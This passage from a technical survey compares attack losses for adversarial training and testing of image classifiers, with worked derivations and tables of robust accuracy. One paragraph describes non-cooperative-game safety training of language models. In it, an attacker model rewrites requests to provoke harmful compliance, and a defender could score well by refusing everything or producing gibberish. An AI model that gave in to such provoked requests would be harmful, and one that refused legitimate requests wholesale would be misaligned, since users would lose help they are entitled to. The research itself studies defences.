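Of two perturbations, the one with the higher cross-entropy is closer to the maximum, regardless of which loss guided the search. In the earlier example with two inputs and nine rivals, the cross-entropy attack was 0.592 short of the true maximum after three steps, and the margin attack was 0.369 short. Even someone who accepts only the ordinary min-max problem should therefore prefer the margin perturbation there. In the three-class example, they should prefer the cross-entropy perturbation, because the cross-entropy step found the true maximum and the margin step did not.

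For a linear classifier, the shortfall also limits how misleading the update can be. Cross-entropy is then convex in the weights, so if the perturbation falls short by $s$, any other weights $\theta'$ satisfy

$$\phi(\theta') \;\ge\; g(\theta', \delta) \;\ge\; \phi(\theta) - s + \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)^\top (\theta' - \theta)$$

With $s = 0$ this is the definition of a subgradient, the usual replacement for a gradient at a kink. A smaller shortfall gives a better approximation to a subgradient. Deep networks are not convex in their weights, so a tighter bound on their loss doesn't guarantee a better update.

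A perturbation that gives a tighter bound may also miss the error. In the ε = 0.8 example, the cross-entropy maximum splits the pressure on the wrong classes equally between the two rivals. The margin perturbation puts 76% of it on the rival that wins, and has a cross-entropy 0.05 lower. Which perturbation makes the better training image depends on whether the goal is to reduce the worst-case cross-entropy or to remove errors.

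Giving attacker and defender the same loss, which makes the game zero-sum, doesn't ensure that training settles on a robust classifier, even when both players optimise exactly. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies training of a linear classifier where attacker and defender take turns playing their best response to each other. This process may never converge, even though the game has a unique pure equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving) and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

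### MMA training and the decision boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues, separates the attack from the update in another way. It looks for the misclassified point closest to an image instead of the worst perturbation within a fixed ε. The margin is the distance $d$ to that point, measured in input space, whereas the margin loss compares logits.

Training tries to increase $d$. In one dimension the boundary lies where the margin loss $M(d, \theta)$ is zero, and differentiating that equation gives

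$$\frac{dd}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial M / \partial \theta}{\partial M / \partial \delta}$$

The denominator is positive because the loss rises as the perturbation crosses the boundary. Lowering the loss at the boundary point therefore pushes the boundary away. Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for networks, under conditions that include a unique nearest error.

For each correctly classified image, the method works as follows:

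1. Run PGD with the perturbation length stored from the image's previous visit.
2. If the attack fails, search further out in the same direction. If it succeeds, search back towards the image.
3. Stop where the loss crosses zero, and store the new length.
4. If this length is below a limit $d_{\max}$, update the weights on cross-entropy at that point.

Misclassified images get an ordinary cross-entropy update with no perturbation.

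MMA's search uses the soft margin $S$, which is zero exactly when $p_y = 1/2$. Cross-entropy is log 2 there, so MMA trains at the point where the defender's loss stops guaranteeing a correct answer. PGD follows the same path on $S$ as on cross-entropy, so MMA changes only where the attack stops. Its results are therefore not evidence about whether the hard margin gives better attack directions.

These are some of the CIFAR-10 results. Each entry is accuracy under a combination of PGD attacks on the network itself and attacks transferred from other networks, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale:

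| Training | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES, released network | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA loses less than a point of clean accuracy against PGD training at ε = 8 and is much more robust to larger perturbations. It is far behind TRADES at ε = 8. In a separate experiment with Euclidean perturbations, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 training images. After PGD training, 37.8% still lay within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA. PGD training at a fixed ε can leave an image much closer to the boundary than ε, because reducing the loss at distance ε doesn't necessarily move the boundary.

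The method also had a masking problem. Training only at boundary points made the loss very flat between the original and the perturbed image, which weakened the PGD attack used in training. Ding and colleagues added the clean cross-entropy to the update, with a weight of one third, to make the loss steeper again.

### Separate objectives for language models

By 2025 the same choice had appeared in safety training for language models, where one model rewrites requests to provoke bad answers and another learns to resist. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe, related information. A zero-sum attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish.

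Paulus and colleagues therefore reward the attacker for making the defender commit a specific mistake, which is complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one. Gibberish is analogous to the correctly classified image with high cross-entropy, because it scores badly on the defender's measure but isn't the failure that training is meant to prevent. The resulting defender resisted attacks better than the original model and kept or improved its usefulness.

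*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) keeps the attacker's and defender's rewards opposite on adversarial prompts. It also adds harmless prompts and separately rewards the defender for being helpful on them, because a defender trained only to resist attacks could succeed by refusing everything.

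## Attacks that combine cross-entropy and margin losses

Since 2020, several groups have looked for a loss, or a sequence of losses, that avoids the weaknesses of both cross-entropy, which can average over rival classes the attack cannot reach, and the margin loss, which follows a single rival class. Most wanted better tests for trained networks, and very few have used such a combination to train one.

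### Dividing the margin by a spread of logits

The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is the "rescaled difference between logits" that AutoAttack uses. Croce and Hein define it as

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit cancels in both differences, and multiplying every logit by a constant cancels in the ratio. A network therefore can't change the loss just by rescaling its output. At logits of (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 at (20, 10, 0).

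For PGD with sign steps, this invariance is not what separates the DLR from the margin loss, because multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change the signs of the margin gradient either. The difference comes from the denominator, which also varies with the input. On a correctly classified image, let $a$ be the true class's lead over the top rival and $b$ its lead over the third-ranked class. Then

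$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b\,\nabla z_{\pi_2} - (b-a)\,\nabla z_y - a\,\nabla z_{\pi_3}}{b^2}$$

At (2, 1, 0) the weights are −0.25 for the true class, 0.5 for the top rival and −0.25 for the third class, so the attack lowers the third class as strongly as the true one. If the two leading rivals are nearly tied, $b-a$ is close to zero and the attack mostly raises one rival at the expense of the other. The DLR thus favours the top rival even more than the margin loss does. In both earlier one-input examples, it takes the same step from δ = 0 as the margin loss, which is right with ten classes and wrong with three.

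On the 43 networks that Croce and Hein tested, the DLR and the margin loss performed almost equally under the best fixed-step PGD, with average robust accuracies of 50.47% and 50.42%. Under Auto-PGD, the averages were 48.53% for the DLR, 49.46% for the margin loss and 54.00% for cross-entropy. The DLR's main benefit is that it avoids the margin loss's largest failures, since the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

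If the true class drops to third place, the numerator and denominator of the DLR loss become equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. This does not matter in testing, because the image is already misclassified by then, but in training the attack would stop making the image harder.

### Measuring the margin in probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, subtract probabilities instead of logits. With $a$ now standing for the top rival, their loss is

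$$\mathrm{PM}(z,y) = p_a - p_y$$

Its relation to cross-entropy takes two lines. The gradient of any probability is $\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$, and cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, so

$$\nabla \mathrm{PM} = p_y\, \nabla \mathrm{CE} + p_a\, \nabla \log p_a$$

The second term belongs to a targeted attack, which raises the probability of class $a$. The margin loss is $\log p_a - \log p_y$, so its gradient is the sum of the same two pieces with equal weights:

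$$\nabla \mathrm{M} = \nabla \mathrm{CE} + \nabla \log p_a$$

The probability margin makes the weights depend on the state of the attack. Working the algebra through, it follows the same kind of average over rivals as cross-entropy does, except that it multiplies the top rival's weight by

$$1 + \frac{1}{p_y - p_a}$$

When the network is almost certain of the true class, this factor is about 2. It rises to 11 when the two probabilities are 0.1 apart, and grows without limit as they become equal. The attack starts close to cross-entropy and becomes a margin attack as the image approaches the decision boundary. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the top rival gets 73% of the upward weight under cross-entropy, 90% under the probability margin and 100% under the margin loss.

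In the ten-class example, this is enough to make the first step go in the right direction. In the three-class example, the step still goes in the wrong direction, but only narrowly, with a weighted slope of 0.04 against 0.5 for the margin loss. The probability margin also shares a weakness with cross-entropy, in that its gradient underflows when the logits are very large.

The guided attack of Sriramanan and colleagues used the loss in 2020, with an extra term, although Xie and colleagues present it as new. Xie and colleagues add a large comparison on 29 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and a two-stage attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). PMA uses one half of the loss, either $p_a$ or $-p_y$, for the first 25 of its 100 steps and the whole loss for the other 75. The published algorithm numbers restarts from 1 and begins the odd ones with $-p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$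 is $p_y \nabla \mathrm{CE}$, so under the sign function a single run of PMA is 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 steps of the probability margin.

The table gives robust accuracy on three of the networks. Every attack except AutoAttack takes 100 steps, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR networks and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L |
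|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.31% | 44.09% | 58.42% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.31% | 39.69% | 59.17% |
| PGD, margin | 68.22% | 39.62% | 58.63% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.10% | 39.47% | 57.24% |
| PGD, rescaled cross-entropy (MIFPE) | 67.51% | 39.05% | 56.69% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.46% | 39.07% | 56.63% |
| Two stages, margin | 67.42% | 38.93% | 56.64% |
| Two stages, probability margin (PMA) | 67.33% | 38.92% | 56.53% |
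| AutoAttack | 67.31% | 38.79% | 56.42% |

Under plain PGD, the probability margin loss outperformed cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on all 29 networks, beating the best of the three by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The advantage was largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. On three of the eleven ImageNet networks, cross-entropy was a slightly stronger attack than the margin loss, so the margin loss's usual advantage over cross-entropy doesn't always hold when there are many classes.

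That comparison leaves out two of the stronger losses. MIFPE, Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, beat the probability margin under plain PGD on 28 of the 29 networks. The same was true of the alternating attack in the 2022 paper on alternating objectives, an attack that switches between losses during the run.

The switch also seems to matter more than the form of the margin. On the CIFAR-10 network, moving from the logit margin to the probability margin gained 0.12 points in plain PGD and 0.09 in the two-stage attack, while adding the first stage to the logit margin gained 0.80. The two-stage attack also uses a different step-size schedule, which starts at 2ε, falls to zero and then starts again, so some of the 0.80 may come from the schedule.

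PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on every network, and it took 3% as long on the one ImageNet network that Xie and colleagues timed. Replacing sign steps with Adam weakened the attack with every loss on all six networks they checked. Under the margin loss, for example, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network rose from 68.22% to 69.22%. Their version of Adam passes the perturbation through a tanh function instead of projecting it, so this result doesn't directly contradict the DeepMind researchers who preferred Adam.

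### One step of cross-entropy, then the ratio

The simplest hybrid appears in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN 2026). They ask whether one untargeted attack can match a targeted attack that tries several classes in turn. Their attack is Auto-PGD with changes only to which loss it maximises and when.

Auto-PGD has an initialisation phase and a main loop. The initialisation computes a gradient at the starting point, averaged over several passes in case the network contains random components. An ordinary network gives the same gradient every time, so the phase amounts to a single gradient. Three variants use this division:

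- Variant A takes the initial gradient from cross-entropy and runs the main loop on the DLR.
- Variant B takes the initial gradient from the DLR and runs the main loop on cross-entropy.
- Variant A+ is variant A with a few extra steps on a third loss before the DLR takes over.

In variant A, then, cross-entropy appears to determine only the first step, but that step is large. Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, which moves any intensity with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, wherever it started. The remaining steps search from the resulting corner of the allowed set.

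The table shows the robust accuracies of Al-Najjar and Jelasity's six networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. They ran each attack for 100 steps with one restart. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. The last column is the running time of the targeted attack divided by that of A+.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | A | A+ | Targeted | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 7.0 |
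| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 5.7 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 6.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 5.1 |

Changing the loss for the first step closes at least half of the gap between the untargeted DLR attack and the targeted one on every network. A+ closes at least two-thirds of it and is within 0.2 points of the targeted attack everywhere except SVHN, where it is 0.70 points behind. All the untargeted attacks take almost the same time.

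"Equal cost" here means the same running time as an ordinary untargeted attack. The paper doesn't test a targeted attack cut down to that running time, say nine targets with eleven steps each, so it doesn't show that the hybrid works better than a targeted attack when running time is fixed. The time saving is also smaller in the tests on four RobustBench networks, which used five restarts. The targeted attack took less than twice as long as A+ in those tests, and A+ was still 0.03 to 0.16 points behind.

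### Does the order matter?

Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude from variant B's weaker results that cross-entropy is the better loss for initialisation and the DLR the better one for the main loop. Their numbers support the second half. The first half looks different once the four combinations are side by side, here for the smaller CIFAR-10 network:

| | Main loop on cross-entropy | Main loop on DLR |
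|---|---|---|
| Initial gradient from cross-entropy | 70.28% | 67.67% |
| Initial gradient from DLR | 69.55% | 68.23% |

If the main loop uses cross-entropy, the attack is stronger when it starts with the DLR loss, and this holds on all eight networks for which the paper reports the four combinations. Starting with the loss that the main loop doesn't use helps. One possible reason is that the first step then goes to a corner that the main loss wouldn't have led to, so both losses influence where the attack searches.

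Besides changing the starting corner, variant A may alter Auto-PGD's step-size schedule. Auto-PGD stores the highest loss it has found, and if that record doesn't improve between two checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the stored point. Cross-entropy is never negative, while the DLR is never positive on a correctly classified image. Unless the code resets the record when the loss changes, a cross-entropy value from the first step would remain the highest until the attack caused a misclassification. The paper doesn't say whether the code resets the record, so anyone reusing the method should check. This effect can't explain the gain in variant B, where the value stored from the first loss is the lower one.

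### What the extra steps in A+ do

A+ begins its main loop by climbing the negative of the targeted DLR, with the tenth-ranked class $t$ as the target:

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from class $t$. At first sight it looks like a bad idea, because the numerator grows when the true class's logit rises. On a correctly classified image, though, that logit is also the first term of the denominator. Write $m$ for the average of the third and fourth logits. The derivative with respect to $z_y$ is then

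$$\frac{z_t - m}{(z_y - m)^2}$$

which is negative, because the tenth-ranked class is below the third and fourth. So the extra steps lower the true class and class $t$, and raise the third- and fourth-ranked classes. They leave the top rival alone. In effect they give the next two rivals a chance before the DLR commits to one, which is what an attack would need if the top rival were a decoy. The paper doesn't track which rivals lead during the attack, so this reading comes from the formula only.

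The attack recomputes $t$ at every step and measures the share of images in the batch whose $t$ has stayed the same. It switches to the DLR loss at the first unusually large jump in that share, and reuses that switching step for later batches. The gain over variant A is modest, between 0.04 and 0.39 points in the table above, where each entry comes from one run.

Judging by their architecture, training method and clean accuracy, four of these networks also appear in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. Their accuracy is 0.02 to 0.11 percentage points lower under PMA than under A+, a difference of 2 to 11 images out of 10,000. The two attacks are quite different, but both start with cross-entropy and end with a margin loss, and after 100 steps they lower accuracy by almost the same amount.

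Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing the untargeted DLR attack in AutoAttack with one of their variants. But the standard AutoAttack already includes the targeted DLR attack with nine targets, and adding an untargeted attack to that helps little. Adding A+ to the targeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 points on any network. On one CIFAR-100 network, adding the untargeted DLR attack instead gave a slightly lower accuracy than adding A+ (44.31% against 44.39%).

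### From testing to training

In the papers just described, Croce and Hein, Xie and colleagues, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity use these attacks only on networks that have already been trained. The ten-step comparison by Gowal and colleagues is evidence against the idea that a stronger attack also produces better training images.

When an attack is used for testing, all that matters for each image is whether the attack caused an error at any step. Training uses the final perturbation of every image, including those on which the attack failed. The network also adapts to the attack during training, which can lead to gradient masking.

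The number of steps also differs. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when PGD succeeds, it often needs fewer than ten steps. The median was three on an undefended ImageNet network. On defended networks, most of the images that PGD broke also took few steps compared with the limit, but some took thousands. The advantage of a hybrid at 100 steps may therefore come largely from a minority of images that are hard to break. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy alone broke 22.2% of the test images, compared with 25.0% for A+.

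A schedule built for 100 steps is also hard to shorten to ten. PMA's first stage would last only two or three steps. Variant A depends on a first step that crosses the whole allowed range, whereas the usual training attack moves each intensity by a quarter of ε per step. The mixtures might still help in training, but only training with them would show whether they do.

### Pairings that have been trained

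*Adversarial Training without Hard Labels* (Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, ESANN 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, does compare trained networks. It replaces the true labels with the outputs of a teacher, a network of the same design trained only on clean images. The update pulls the new network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images towards the teacher's prediction on the clean image, and towards each other. One version measures these differences with the KL divergence between probabilities, the other with the mean squared difference between logits. In each version, the attack maximises the same measure between the clean and perturbed outputs.

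They trained ResNet-18 networks with ten sign steps of size 2 at ε = 8 and averaged three runs. The last four columns give accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

| Attack loss | Update loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| KL divergence | TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
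| KL divergence | Teacher, KL divergence | 84.71% | 49.46% | 58.74% | 23.56% |
| Squared logit difference | Teacher, squared logit difference | 86.33% | 50.56% | 62.25% | 24.20% |

The attack in the last row is the least connected to errors in the table. It ignores the label, and it can raise its loss by shifting all the logits equally, which changes no probability. The network trained with it still has the best clean and robust accuracy in the table. However, the KL version reached 25.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with a lower weight on the teacher, so the logit version isn't always ahead.

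None of the rows uses a margin loss. The second and third rows use the same attack loss but different updates. On CIFAR-10, the teacher lowers robust accuracy by 0.80 points and raises clean accuracy by 0.62 points. The last two rows differ in both attack and update, so either could account for the 1.10-point difference in robust accuracy.

### An AI agent's training attack

One experiment with a different purpose did use a mixture of cross-entropy and margin losses in training. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods. Each of its 140 tasks lets an agent rewrite one component of a working system. In one task the component is the adversarial trainer, meaning both the attack and the update. The agent can't change the networks, data, learning-rate schedule or evaluation attacks. The test measures clean and robust accuracy with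 a small network on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. The baselines are standard training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES, MART and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the weights during training.

The agent running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, wrote an attack that climbs

$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y) + \log\big(1 + e^{\mathrm{M}(z,y)}\big)$$

The second term is the cross-entropy over only the true class and the top rival. Adding it gives the top rival extra weight without dropping the others. At logits of (2, 1, 0), the top rival gets 85% of the upward weight, between cross-entropy's 73% and the probability margin's 90%. On a confident network the factor is again about 2. From δ = 0, this loss takes the right first step in both the ten-class and the three-class example. None of the other losses in this section's worked comparisons does so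 in both. These examples show only that a moderate mixture can avoid both errors.

The agent changed much more than the attack loss. Its update adds three terms: cross-entropy on the clean image, cross-entropy on the perturbed image against a softened label, and the same margin term as in the attack. The update gives more weight to images with a low margin or low confidence. The agent also starts the attack from noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one intensity level, whereas standard PGD starts from a random point in the allowed set.

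Lyu and colleagues report scores by area and give no separate score for this trainer. On their scale, the worst baseline for each measurement gets 0 and the best gets 50. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4 over the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, the highest of five agents, and the best human baselines averaged 45.6. Those eight tasks also cover subjects such as privacy and poisoned data, so the average is only weak evidence about the attack.

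The human experts who reviewed the code called this trainer the most distinctive of the five and noted that only GPT-5.4 had considered the logit margin explicitly. But the agent running on Qwen 3.6 Plus got the best results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the worst on MNIST, with a trainer that used a TRADES-style attack and gave more weight to images with low confidence under attack. The two trainers differ in their updates as well as their attacks, so the ranking doesn't count against the margin term. Retraining GPT-5.4's version with the margin term removed only from the attack would show whether it helped.
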